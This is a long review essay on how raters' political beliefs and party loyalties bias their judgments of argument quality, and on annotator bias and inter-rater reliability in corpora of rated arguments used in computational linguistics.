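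Deans-Browne and colleagues list the claims in their 2024 conference paper. Four lean left: human activity is primarily responsible for climate change, abortion should be legal in the US, kneeling during the national anthem is an appropriate form of protest, and private prisons are not well run. The other four lean right: fracking is in the country's best interest, "three strikes" laws are an appropriate way to punish reoffenders, further gun control is unnecessary, and cancel culture is bad for society. Some of the claims are largely factual and others largely moral.

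The good arguments summarised points from ProCon.org, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, gives the example of an argument about guns that compares the American gun homicide rate with the average for 22 other rich countries. The bad arguments in the first two experiments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. The researchers did not match flaws to topics systematically.

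According to Hedrih, they then checked the materials on a separate group of 49 Americans, most of them Democrats, who saw the good and bad arguments side by side and confirmed that the good ones seemed better. The risk of using a one-sided pretest group, which the carbon-tax example illustrated, is smaller here if both arguments in each pair supported the same conclusion, since a Democrat who dislikes the conclusion would dislike it in both versions. Some risk remains because the good version may rest on a premise that only one party accepts.

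Participants in the first experiment could tell the good arguments from the bad ones, but Hedrih reports that whether they agreed affected their ratings roughly three times as much as quality did. The 2024 conference paper, citing an earlier version of the same research, puts the figure at around 2.5 times.

This design may lead people who have just stated their opinions to assume that they should use them in their ratings. For this reason, half the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments before stating any beliefs. The order made no apparent difference.

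### How much larger the effect of agreement is

For the study in the conference paper, Deans-Browne and colleagues recruited 187 native English speakers in the US. They excluded 35, 34 of them for failing attention checks, and analysed the answers of the other 152. Every argument was 75 words long and was either good, inconsistent (with a statement in the middle that went against the conclusion), or based on a public figure's endorsement.

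For each extra point of belief in a claim, participants rated arguments for it 0.30 points higher and arguments against it 0.35 points lower. The researchers multiplied the average, 0.325, by the six steps on the belief scale to get a gap of 1.95 points between the ratings given by the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents.

In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), the same group repeated the task with good and inconsistent arguments. This time they asked people to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion, and analysed data from 112 of them. The table gives the gaps from both experiments. The second row, for people one step either side of the midpoint, is calculated from the reported slopes.

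| Gap in rating, on a six-point scale | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest supporters and strongest opponents | 1.95 | 1.20 |
| Mild supporters and mild opponents | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Good and inconsistent arguments | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Good and authority-based arguments | 1.45 | Not tested |

In the 2024 experiment, the effect of agreement was 1.3 times the effect of quality when the authority-based arguments are used as the bad ones, and 2.5 times when the inconsistent ones are used. Even worse arguments would have lowered the ratio further. These ratios also compare people at opposite ends of the belief scale. Between mild supporters and mild opponents, agreement mattered less than quality in both experiments.

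So agreement matters more than quality when people with extreme views read arguments with these particular flaws, but no single ratio would hold for all arguments and all raters. The more useful finding is that ratings from a strong supporter and a strong opponent differ by one to two points on a six-point scale, which could easily exceed the difference between two competent arguments.

The agreement effect seems dependable, though most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers. *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in FORRT's public register of replications, lists only the 2024 conference paper as a successful replication of the *Cognition* paper. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found the same pattern in two experiments on immigration and asylum with 840 British adults. That extends the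 result to another country, but Deans-Browne was again one of the researchers.

The 2025 experiment also tested whether memory could explain the agreement effect. A congenial argument might remind people of other points in its favour that they know, and they might then give the argument credit for those points. If so, they should be more likely to recognise congenial statements in a later memory test, including statements they never read. The researchers gave participants a surprise test with ten statements per argument. Beliefs did not affect memory in the same way for all the arguments, and the researchers concluded that memory could not explain the effect. They also acknowledge that, as the Bayesian account of argument implies, the effect need not be irrational.

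### The same sentences with opposite conclusions

Supporters and opponents usually read different material in these experiments. An argument for legal abortion and an argument against it cite different facts, so one may simply be better than the other. The third experiment in the *Cognition* paper had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, which made it possible to remove most of this difference.

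Hedrih explains that, for each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the inconsistent argument used essentially the same sentences, but the researchers changed the order and the conclusion. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own leaning. Because the two texts were almost the same, better facts or better writing on one side could not explain these preferences.

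Hedrih takes this as confirmation that prior beliefs, not the argument itself, drove the ratings. The result shows that the ratings depended on the rater as well as the text, but not that anyone made a mistake. Suppose two arguments share the premises that a carbon tax would spare future people a good deal of hardship and that it would burden poor households today, but one concludes that we should adopt the tax and the other that we should reject it. Raters who weigh future hardship differently, like the two in the earlier example, could disagree about which conclusion those premises support better.

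The reordering therefore controls for the content of the evidence but not for the weight that people give it. The same result would be harder to defend on a factual question, where the weights depend less on values. The design is still one of the neatest in this literature, and researchers could reuse it to estimate how much of a rating comes from the conclusion alone.

Participants also surprisingly rated the inconsistent arguments above the authority-based ones, by 0.66 points in the 2024 experiment. Deans-Browne and colleagues suggest that readers overlooked the contradictions because the individual statements were strong. But writers who weigh pros and cons often admit points against their own conclusion, and a charitable reader may have taken the inconsistent arguments for clumsy attempts to do this. The abortion example is harder to read this way, since it presents the objection that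 abortion treats human lives as disposable and never answers it.

### Discernment and leniency

A rater who gives her own side higher marks might be unable to see the flaws in arguments she agrees with, or she might see them and apply a lower standard. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, distinguishes these possibilities. Psychologists first used it for tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone had sounded, in which some people hear better than others and some are readier to say yes.

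Suppose a rater reads 100 good and 100 bad arguments for each side and calls each argument acceptable or flawed. The percentages below come from an illustration in Wolfe and Kurby (2016), *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, where they describe two different people rather than one.

| | Arguments for her side | Arguments for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Good arguments she accepts | 80% | 60% |
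| Bad arguments she accepts | 40% | 20% |
| Discernment (*d′*) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Strictness (*C*) | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The last two rows use these formulas, where *H* is the share of good arguments accepted and *F* is the share of bad arguments accepted:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*C* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A *d′* of zero means the rater cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. If there are as many good arguments as bad, a negative *C* means she accepts more than half of what she reads.

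This rater tells good arguments from bad equally well on both sides, but she is more lenient towards her own. If she had accepted 80% of the good arguments for her side and 60% of the bad ones, her *d′* for that side would have dropped to 0.6, and she would also have had trouble seeing the flaws in its arguments.

If partisans differ only in leniency, a researcher can still use their ratings to rank arguments for the same conclusion, because the leniency raises all of those ratings. But the ratings are misleading for comparing arguments for opposite conclusions. If partisans also lose discernment, even the ranking within one side is less reliable.

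Wolfe and Kurby ran three experiments with 40, 118 and 173 American students. The researchers wrote 40 one-sentence arguments about whether spanking is an effective form of discipline and whether violence on television causes real violence. Half of the arguments had a relevant reason and the rest had an irrelevant one, as in the argument that television violence does not cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males. The students had to decide whether the reason supported the claim.

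In all three experiments, students were more lenient towards arguments whose claim they believed, but no better or worse at telling relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. The second experiment included students with no firm view on the topic, and they were no better at this than the others. This is evidence against the idea that researchers can get better ratings simply by finding neutral people, although neutral people would have no side to favour.

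The third experiment added questions from the entrance test for American law schools. Students who did well on them were more discerning, but they favoured their own side just as much. More discerning students did show less bias in the second and third experiments when rating arguments in favour of spanking, but not when rating arguments against it or on either side of the television question.

Deans-Browne and colleagues found a similar pattern with their longer arguments. The gap between ratings of good and bad arguments was about the same at every level of belief, so agreement seemed to shift all the ratings by about the same amount. But this may depend on the analysis. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, a 2023 conference abstract by Deans-Browne and Singmann, describes a signal detection analysis of ratings from this kind of task, with the six-point scale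 reduced to two categories. In that analysis, people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. They did not find this with their ordinary statistical model, and they say the difference may come from the assumptions of the two methods.

The syllogism results seem to point the other way again, since participants in the study by Evans and colleagues were worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) dispute that reading too, and argue that belief bias in syllogisms is mainly a change in leniency. The evidence that people judge their own side's arguments more leniently is much stronger than the evidence about how agreement affects their ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

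### When there is a right answer to check against

The most recent study to use signal detection avoids deciding which arguments are good. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked Germans to judge factual claims as true or false, and took the correct answers from official statistics and scientific sources. Each correct answer suits one side of politics. For example, the claim that Germany emits much less carbon dioxide per person than China is false, which suits the left, while the claim that building an electric car takes more energy than building a combustion-engine car is true, which suits the right.

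The researchers measured bias as the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of claim. A person who is right about 80% of the claims that suit the right and 60% of those that suit the left would score z(80%) − z(60%), or about 0.6, which indicates a bias to the right. This index differs from Wolfe and Kurby's strictness, which measures how readily someone says yes.

The first study, with 446 people, reduced 30 candidate claims to 20. The second used those 20 with another 1,359 people. People who were biased in one direction on climate and energy tended to be biased in the same direction on migration and domestic security (a correlation of 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match). People who knew more about politics were slightly more biased in one direction or the other (a correlation of 0.15), and education made almost no difference.

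The study also offers evidence on whether party loyalty or values explain the bias. Among 1,005 participants, age, sex and party explained 28% of the variation in bias, and adding political values raised this to 47%. When the researchers entered values first, adding party raised the figure only from 45% to 47%. In Germany, where several parties share similar values, people seem to favour facts that suit their values even when party has little influence. The comparison somewhat overstates the role of values, because one of the items used to measure them, "Climate change worries me", is very close to the subject of half the claims.

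The way the researchers chose the claims is a more serious problem. Among other conditions, they kept a claim only if political orientation predicted, in the direction they expected, who would answer it correctly. A scale made this way will almost inevitably show that the left and the right make different errors. O'Keefe found the same kind of circularity in the pretests for strong and weak messages. Selecting on left–right orientation in both subject areas probably also raised the correlation between them. The selection does not explain why knowledge failed to reduce bias, or why values predicted bias better than party did.

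A wrong answer also doesn't necessarily come from judging evidence badly. The participants saw claims without any evidence, and someone who reads a newspaper that suits her politics will know more facts that support her side. The study is therefore better evidence of what partisans believe than of how they rate arguments.

### Reasons from the other party

In the experiments described so far, the raters who gave low marks also disagreed with the conclusion. *The partisan penalty*, a 2026 preprint reporting four studies with a total of 4,406 participants, separated the effect of agreeing with the conclusion from the effect of party. Participants rated the quality of reasons for and against political statements that they had endorsed or rejected.

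In the first three studies, people gave lower ratings to reasons that came from the other party, even when the person giving the reason shared their position. People who only leaned towards a party did this too. Measuring only whether raters agreed with the conclusion would miss this effect.

People who reach the same conclusion often do so from different values, so they can disagree about which arguments for it are good. One opponent of the death penalty may object that it costs too much, and another that the state has no right to kill. Each may think the other's reason is irrelevant. They would then be disagreeing about relevance and weight, much as careful raters with different values do.

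The fourth study found a second effect, which differences in content can't explain. The researchers showed people the same reason, in the same words, with different party labels, and the ratings changed with the label. When they swapped the labels, the preference reversed.

Trusting one's own party can be reasonable when one has to take a speaker's word for something, but the speaker's party should matter much less when a reason is given with its own support. The effect may therefore include some real bias, and how much depends on how far the reasons relied on facts that the raters could not check. In further analyses that the researchers describe as exploratory, the penalty appeared smaller among people who felt warmly towards the other party and larger among people whom disagreement made angry.

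Anyone who collects ratings can avoid the second effect by removing names and party labels. This would presumably reduce the first effect much less, because a rater can still recognise and dislike the kind of reason the other party gives.

### Rating the form of an argument

If people cannot ignore an argument's conclusion, a researcher might ask them to judge only its form, on topics with no political content. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025) tested something close to this in *And the Next Thing You Know*, using slippery-slope arguments, which warn that a small step will lead to much worse ones. One example claimed that if you eat one cookie tonight, you will want ten tomorrow and soon regain the 15 pounds you lost.

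In the first study, 200 Americans rated six such arguments on a nine-point scale from "completely illogical" to "completely logical". The researchers told them that it did not matter whether they agreed with the conclusion, but more conservative participants still rated the arguments as more logical. The standardised coefficient was 0.31, so people who were one standard deviation more conservative gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation higher. The researchers found the same pattern in the Netherlands, Finland and Chile, with coefficients between 0.19 and 0.24. These effects are modest and leave most of the variation between raters unexplained.

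To check whether conservatives simply give higher ratings to everything, the researchers asked some people to rate ordinary statements on the same subjects, such as that if you eat one cookie tonight, you will have eaten extra calories. Conservatism did not predict ratings of these statements, but the difference between the two kinds of statement was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

A further study of 500 people gives stronger evidence. It compared full slippery-slope arguments with versions that left out the middle step, so that Dan's extra five dollars today led straight to bankruptcy. Conservatism predicted ratings of the full arguments, with a coefficient of 0.20, but had no relation to ratings of the shortened ones. This time the difference was significant (p = 0.01).

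In another study, participants who relied more on intuition found the arguments more logical, and this statistically accounted for part of the political difference. The study measured how people think without trying to change it, so it cannot establish that intuition was the cause.

The conclusions were about diets, spending and chores, so the usual agreement effect cannot explain these results. The results are evidence against the idea that ratings of form are politically neutral. Suppose that opponents of assisted dying mostly argue that a narrow law will gradually become a broad one, while supporters mostly appeal to the wishes of patients. A panel of liberals might give the opponents lower marks than a panel of conservatives would, even if everyone tried to ignore the issue itself.

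The raters were probably judging more than form, though. When the researchers asked a different group how likely the chains of events were, conservatives gave higher estimates. Someone who expects small lapses to grow into large ones has a reason to find the cookie argument more logical, and she cannot check that expectation by looking at the argument's form. In everyday arguments, whether the conclusion follows from the premises usually depends on how the world works, so raters have to use beliefs that may vary with their politics.

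### Who decides which arguments are good

Researchers can compare a rater's marks with her beliefs without any standard of quality, but they need to know how good the arguments were to say that she gave too much weight to her beliefs and too little to quality. In the studies of everyday arguments, the researchers relied on their own labels to judge quality.

Hardly anyone would object to the labels for Wolfe and Kurby's irrelevant reasons, but the political arguments are harder to label. One of the arguments labeled good in the 2024 experiment defends legal abortion on the grounds that the law under *Roe v. Wade* balanced a woman's right to control her body against an unborn child's right to life. It assumes that a fetus "only has the potential for life as we know it" once it could survive outside the womb. An opponent of legal abortion who believes that life in the morally important sense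 begins at conception will reject this premise and give the argument a low mark. The analysis counts her mark as an effect of belief on the rating of a good argument, although by her own standard she has correctly marked down an argument with an unacceptable premise.

The authority-based version appeals to Joe Biden, who was president at the time. Most people would call this a weak reason, since being president does not make someone an expert on the ethics of abortion. Other appeals to authority are harder to classify, because their strength depends on how expert and trustworthy the authority is. Deans-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether people with different beliefs would agree on how expert and trustworthy a given authority is.

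The participants' ratings provide some support for the labels. Supporters and opponents of the claims both rated the good arguments above the inconsistent ones, and the inconsistent ones above the authority-based ones, by similar margins, so people with opposite views can evidently recognise some of the same flaws. If the labels had merely reflected the researchers' politics, the two sides should have disagreed about the order.

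That agreement is about gross flaws that the researchers put in on purpose. The experiments contain no standard for deciding whether the best argument for legal abortion is better than the best argument against it, and both count as "good". Some researchers have sought a more independent standard by asking specialists. Stanovich and West, for example, had eight philosophers confirm the labels for their Argument Evaluation Test. But specialists have beliefs about abortion too, and these experiments give little reason to expect that reasoning skill alone would stop those beliefs from affecting their ratings.

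## How far raters agree in collections of rated arguments

Researchers who have no independent standard of quality often ask several people to rate the same argument and check how far they agree. Computer scientists have built many collections of rated arguments this way, mostly to train and test programs that predict how good an argument is. They call the collections corpora and the raters annotators, and they usually report inter-rater reliability, a measure of how far different raters give the same argument the same rating. On value-laden issues, reliability can be high even though the ratings are wrong, or low even though the raters were careful.

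### How Krippendorff's alpha works

The most common measure in this field is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For ratings on a numerical scale, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same argument. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if two ratings of the same argument differ as much on average as two ratings picked at random, and negative if they differ more.

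Suppose one rater gives four arguments 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter rater gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their ratings always differ by one point, so the observed disagreement is 1. The average squared difference between any two of the eight ratings is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − (1 ÷ 3.43) = 0.71. Alpha is below 1 because it counts the second rater's strictness as disagreement. The correlation between the two raters is still 1, because it measures only whether their ratings rise and fall together.

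Alpha also depends on how varied the ratings are. Suppose two raters sort 100 arguments into good and bad. Both call 90 of them good, and each calls a different five of the remaining ten bad. They agree on 90% of the arguments, but alpha is about −0.05, because almost every rating is "good", so two ratings picked at random would match slightly more than 90% of the time. A corpus in which nearly all the arguments are competent can therefore have a low alpha even if the raters are careful.

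### A panel of supporters and opponents

Suppose ten people rate four arguments about the carbon tax on a five-point scale. The strong arguments deserve a 4 and the weak ones a 3. Every rater can tell strong from weak, but each adds a point to arguments for her own side and subtracts a point from arguments for the other.

| Argument | Worth | Each supporter's rating | Each opponent's rating | Mean, 5 supporters and 5 opponents | Mean, 8 supporters and 2 opponents |
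|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for the tax | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Weak, for the tax | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Strong, against the tax | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Weak, against the tax | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |

Supporters agree perfectly with one another, and so do opponents, but the correlation between the two sides is −0.6. The balanced panel's mean ratings match each argument's actual quality. The panel of eight supporters and two opponents ranks the weak argument for the tax above the strong argument against it. This happens whenever supporters make up more than three-quarters of the panel.

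A researcher who looked only at reliability would choose the wrong panel:

| Panel | Alpha | Weak argument for the tax minus strong argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 supporters | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| 8 supporters, 2 opponents | 0.45 | +0.2 |
| 5 supporters, 5 opponents | 0.13 | −1.0 (correct) |

The ten supporters have perfect reliability because they all have the same bias. The balanced panel's low alpha comes entirely from systematic disagreement, since nobody in the example makes a random error.

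Random errors would also lower alpha, but they would tend to cancel out in a larger panel. Bias would remain unless the mix of raters changed, since 80 supporters and 20 opponents would produce the same means as eight and two. Comparisons between arguments for the same conclusion are safer, as with the lenient raters described earlier, because the strong argument for the tax scores a point higher than the weak one in every panel.

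The balanced panel gets the right answer only because the two sides are equally biased. If opponents shifted their ratings by half a point instead of a full point, the strong argument for the tax would average 4.25 and the equally strong argument against it 3.75. In real research, nobody knows the true worth of the arguments, so researchers can't directly check whether the two sides are equally biased. If they have recorded which side each rater is on, they can at least compare reliability within each side with reliability across the two sides.

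### Ratings of logic, rhetoric and dialectic

In computer science, the best-known scheme for rating arguments comes from Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. They surveyed theories of argument and drew up 15 dimensions of quality: overall quality, three main dimensions and 11 narrower ones.

| Main dimension | What the rater judges | Narrower dimensions |
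|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | Whether the argument persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | Whether the argument helps people to settle their disagreement | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

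Cogency is the standard that Johnson and Blair introduced. Effectiveness is a rater's guess about how persuasive an argument is. Raters decide how to weight the dimensions in the overall score, so a corpus's "quality" score can combine cogency and effectiveness, which researchers may need to keep separate.

According to *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts rated 320 posts from a debate website, 20 on each of 16 controversial topics, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) calculated a slightly lower 0.44 for overall quality, using all three experts' ratings of the 304 posts that counted as arguments. The experts had developed the rating scheme themselves in a 2017 paper, so their disagreements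 are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with it.

In the follow-up *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (2017), Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues had 102 online workers rate the same 304 posts, with ten ratings for each. They found an alpha of 0.43 between the workers' and experts' average ratings of overall quality, and concluded that the crowd did almost as well as the experts. But averages contain less random error than individual ratings. When Romberg and colleagues compared the workers' individual ratings with one another, alpha was only 0.14.

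Together, these figures are good evidence for averaging workers' ratings. Individual workers agreed only slightly with one another, but their average partly agreed with the experts' average, which suggests that much of the workers' disagreement was random. Five workers per post were not enough, though. When Wachsmuth and colleagues split the ten ratings into two groups of five, alpha with the experts on cogency was 0.38 for one group and 0.05 for the other. Even with all ten, alpha was −0.17 on global sufficiency, meaning whether an argument answers the obvious objections.

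They also compared the experts' ratings with an earlier corpus in which Habernal and Gurevych had asked online workers which of two arguments was more convincing. Across 736 pairs, the argument that workers preferred usually had the higher expert rating for overall quality, and the correlation between the two orderings was 0.64. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, so, as in the invented panel, a rater's own position should have affected their judgment of both about equally. The result suggests that crowds and experts recognise some of the same differences between arguments for a single conclusion. The comparison did not test whether they would agree about arguments for opposite conclusions.

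### When the subject is a debate

Lauscher, Ng and colleagues built a much larger corpus with a simpler version of the scheme (*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, 2020). The corpus has 5,285 texts from question-and-answer forums, debate forums and restaurant reviews. Linguists and online workers rated them on a five-point scale for overall quality and the three main dimensions, using guiding questions based on the narrower dimensions. The researchers averaged each group's ratings into a single score.

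With the simpler instructions, alpha between the crowd's average rating and the original experts' average rating on 200 of the older debate posts was 0.55 for overall quality, compared with 0.43 in the earlier crowd study. So part of the disagreement in the earlier study probably came from its instructions.

On the new texts, agreement between linguists and crowd workers depended heavily on the source. For overall quality, alpha was 0.53 for the question-and-answer posts, 0.33 for the restaurant reviews and 0.19 for the debate posts. Raters' own opinions could explain this pattern, since people have stronger views about politics than about restaurants. But the corpus doesn't include the raters' opinions, so nobody can use it to test that explanation. The debate posts may also have varied less in quality, which would lower alpha for the reason given earlier.

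Raters sometimes disagreed because they understood the text differently. One debate post defended government censorship by saying that without it someone might challenge "Our Leader's beliefs", and ended "Everyone wins." Three linguists rated its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2. The post looks like satire, and Lauscher and colleagues report that sarcasm, irony and rhetorical questions repeatedly led their raters to disagree. If one rater reads such a post as satire and another reads it literally, they are judging arguments for opposite conclusions.

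### Readers whose politics were known

For *Challenge or Empower* (2018), El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues recruited 24 American graduates, 12 liberal and 12 conservative according to a Pew Research Center quiz. Three liberals and three conservatives read each of 1,000 *New York Times* editorials, without seeing the headline or the newspaper's name. Each rater reported whether the editorial had challenged or reinforced their view, and how strongly.

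If we ignore the strength of the effect, alpha was 0.32 among the liberals and 0.29 among the conservatives, but only 0.16 for all the readers together. As in the invented panel, people agreed more within each side than across the two, though the difference was smaller here.

However, the wording of the question creates some of this gap. An editorial in favour of gun control should reinforce most liberals' views and challenge most conservatives', so a liberal and a conservative who thought equally well of it should give different answers. A fairer comparison ignores the direction of the effect and considers only whether the editorial had one. Alpha was still lower overall (0.17) than among liberals (0.30) or conservatives (0.32), so the wording cannot explain the whole gap.

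These ratings also measure effects on readers rather than quality. "No effect" meant that the reader found nothing new and noteworthy for or against their view, so a conservative could find an editorial well argued but familiar and still report no effect. Alpha was fairly low even within each side. The researchers attributed this to the subjective task and the uneven distribution of answers, since only 687 of the 6,000 responses reported a challenge.

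El Baff and colleagues then defined quality by the majority answer within each side, rather than by an average of the two sides. They counted an editorial as high quality if it challenged both sides, or if it challenged one and reinforced the other. An editorial that reinforced one side and had no effect on the other counted as fairly low quality. Of the 770 editorials with a reported majority on each side, 41 were high quality.

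Under this rule, adding liberals to the panel would not automatically raise a liberal editorial's score, because the conservatives' majority would still be counted separately. But the rule defines quality by effects on readers, so O'Keefe's objection to the persuasion pretests also applies to it. The rule would also give a low mark to a sound argument that conservatives had already heard and rejected.

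### How instructions change the differences between groups

Instructions can affect how much groups differ as well as how much raters agree overall. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,013 Americans, with nearly equal numbers of liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each participant labelled about ten of 600 sentences on cloning or the minimum wage, deciding whether each contained a claim or an argument. This is a simpler task than rating an argument's quality. The researchers gave each participant one of four sets of instructions, adapted from earlier studies.

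| What the participant had to find | Did liberals and conservatives label the sentences differently? |
|---|---|
| An opinionated claim, whatever its position on the topic | No significant difference |
| A claim for or against the topic | Yes (p ≤ 0.01) |
| Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | Yes (p ≤ 0.0001) |
| Evidence for or against the topic | Yes (p ≤ 0.001) |

Men and women also differed significantly under the last three sets of instructions, and conservative men accepted the most sentences. The researchers found that the complexity of the instructions did not explain the pattern. One possible explanation is that participants used their own political views to decide which side a sentence favoured. Only the instructions in the top row did not ask them to make that decision. But the four sets differed in other ways too, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

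Even when participants were looking for any opinionated claim, they often disagreed with people from other groups about which sentences contained one. The groups accepted similar shares of the sentences, so much of this disagreement may have been random. But groups can have similar overall results and still be biased, as in the invented panel, where supporters and opponents both give an average rating of 3.5 while favouring opposite arguments. To find that kind of bias, a researcher has to look at the arguments for each side separately.

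Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also compared the new labels with the original labels in the corpus that supplied the sentences. Liberals' labels matched the original ones best under three of the four sets of instructions, so the researchers inferred that the original annotators were probably liberal. If so, anyone who trained a program on the original labels would have unknowingly built one group's idea of what an argument is into it.

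### Who the annotators are

People who use these collections can rarely check for this kind of bias. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 collections of ratings related to argument quality and found that 45 gave no information about the annotators. The others mostly reported education or age. Only five recorded the annotators' positions on the issues, and only three their political views. Only 24 included each annotator's individual ratings, which are needed to calculate agreement within and between groups.

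Students and researchers with a background in computational linguistics or computer science did the labelling for more than half of the collections annotated by hand. Only five collections had annotators chosen to balance or represent a characteristic such as political views, gender or the make-up of a country's population. Knowing a rater's education is not enough to know her opinion on an issue, since two linguists can disagree about abortion.

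Some teams also selected annotators for agreement. In 18 collections they chose people who were consistent with experts, and in three they excluded people who disagreed with their fellow annotators. Such exclusions can remove someone who clicks at random, but they can also remove people with a minority view. Dropping the two opponents of the tax from the invented panel of ten would raise alpha from 0.45 to 1, but the strong argument against the tax would then score one point lower than the weak argument for it.

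Romberg and colleagues compared three groups who had rated the overall quality of the 304 debate posts: the original experts, students new to the task, and the crowd workers.

| Whose individual ratings | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.44 |
| Students | 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.14 |
| Experts and students together | 0.13 |
| Experts and crowd workers together | 0.18 |
| Students and crowd workers together | 0.08 |

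They also calculated that a program that perfectly predicted the experts' average would miss the students' average by 0.69 points on a scale only two points wide. The students' averages were almost unrelated to those of either other group. The corpus does not include the raters' positions on the topics, so this could reflect training, carelessness or opinion. The experts' greater agreement may reflect skill, or a view of good argument that they came to share while writing the definitions together. The same doubt applies to any expert panel whose members have similar backgrounds.

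### Predicting where raters will disagree

If a program could predict which arguments would divide people, researchers could collect more ratings for those arguments. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict disagreement in the related task of identifying the human values behind an argument. For example, one person linked the argument that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront" to universalism, and another linked it to achievement and personal security.

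The researchers used four annotators and eight values to compare two methods of identifying arguments that annotators disagree about. In the first, they trained language models to predict each annotator's answers and flagged an argument if the predictions differed. In the second, they trained models to predict disagreement directly. They scored both methods with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the disputed cases without flagging many undisputed ones. The first method scored between 0.25 and 0.36 and the second between 0.65 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing.

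Direct prediction therefore looks feasible, but the comparison somewhat favours it. The researchers added paraphrased sentences to balance disputed and undisputed cases for the direct method, but could not do this for the other method. Four annotators, all from a Western background, are too few to show which arguments would divide a wider public. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between annotators may be noise. If so, a model would partly be learning which sentences are confusing.

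The annotators were judging which value an argument promotes, not how good it is, and people can agree on one and disagree on the other. The annotators' disagreements still matter for Bench-Capon's model, which relies on assigning a value to each argument. Two people who rank values the same way may reach different verdicts if they assign different values to the same argument.

### Averaging ratings or keeping groups separate

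Researchers have traditionally combined the ratings of each argument into one score by taking an average or a majority vote. A single score makes it easier to rank arguments and train programs, and the crowd study shows that averaging can recover information from very noisy ratings. Averaging also reduces the influence of mistakes, such as a misread sentence or a careless click.

Romberg and colleagues argue for keeping individual ratings, an approach that computer scientists call perspectivism. They hold that several assessments of one argument can be valid, and that a majority vote can leave out the views of smaller groups entirely. An average also hides whether raters agree. The strong argument for the carbon tax averages 4 on the balanced panel although nobody gives it a 4, and it would have the same average if everyone did. Romberg and colleagues concede that legitimate differences of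 view are difficult to tell from errors, so keeping every rating means keeping some mistakes. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues write that "bias – not disagreement – is what has to be mitigated", a position that is compatible with some averaging.

Perspectivists are clearly right that researchers should publish individual ratings, because nobody can recover them from an average. Publishing them along with each rater's position on the issue takes little effort beyond some care over privacy.

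It is harder to say which summary a researcher should use. Romberg and colleagues recommend annotators who represent a particular population, which suits someone who wants to know what that population thinks of an argument, but not someone who wants to compare the two sides' arguments fairly. If 70% of the country supports the carbon tax, a representative panel would give the two strong arguments in the invented example average ratings of 4.4 and 3.6, although they are equally good. A panel with equal numbers from each side avoids this if the two sides are equally biased, but it would be a strange choice on a question where nearly everyone who has studied the evidence agrees. Statistical models that adjust for a rater's position also need assumptions.

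When raters disagree about values, even a balanced average reflects a particular position on those values. Of the two raters discussed earlier, the one who gave future hardship full weight saw a net gain of 40 from the tax, and the one who gave it half weight saw a net loss of 10. Their average is a net gain of 15, the result of giving future hardship three-quarters weight. Neither rater holds that view or has given a reason for it. A researcher who reports only the average is in effect taking a position on what we owe future people. Reporting each side's ratings lets readers see that the result depends on that position.

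## Expert panels as the standard of argument quality

The three experts who rated the debate posts agreed with one another more than students or crowd workers did, and many researchers treat such a panel as the standard for judging other raters. On a value-laden issue, a panel can serve as a standard only if its members know something about arguments that other people don't and base their ratings on that knowledge rather than on their opinions on the issue.

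### Who counts as an expert

In some research, the choice of experts is obvious. Deans-Browne and colleagues describe an experiment by Hopkins and colleagues (2016) on explanations of scientific phenomena. The good explanations came from researchers and textbooks, and expert consultants checked that they were clear and accurate. Hopkins and colleagues made the bad ones by replacing the key information with a restatement of the phenomenon or with material that explained nothing. Specialists can check explanations this way because their field already has an accepted account of the phenomenon.

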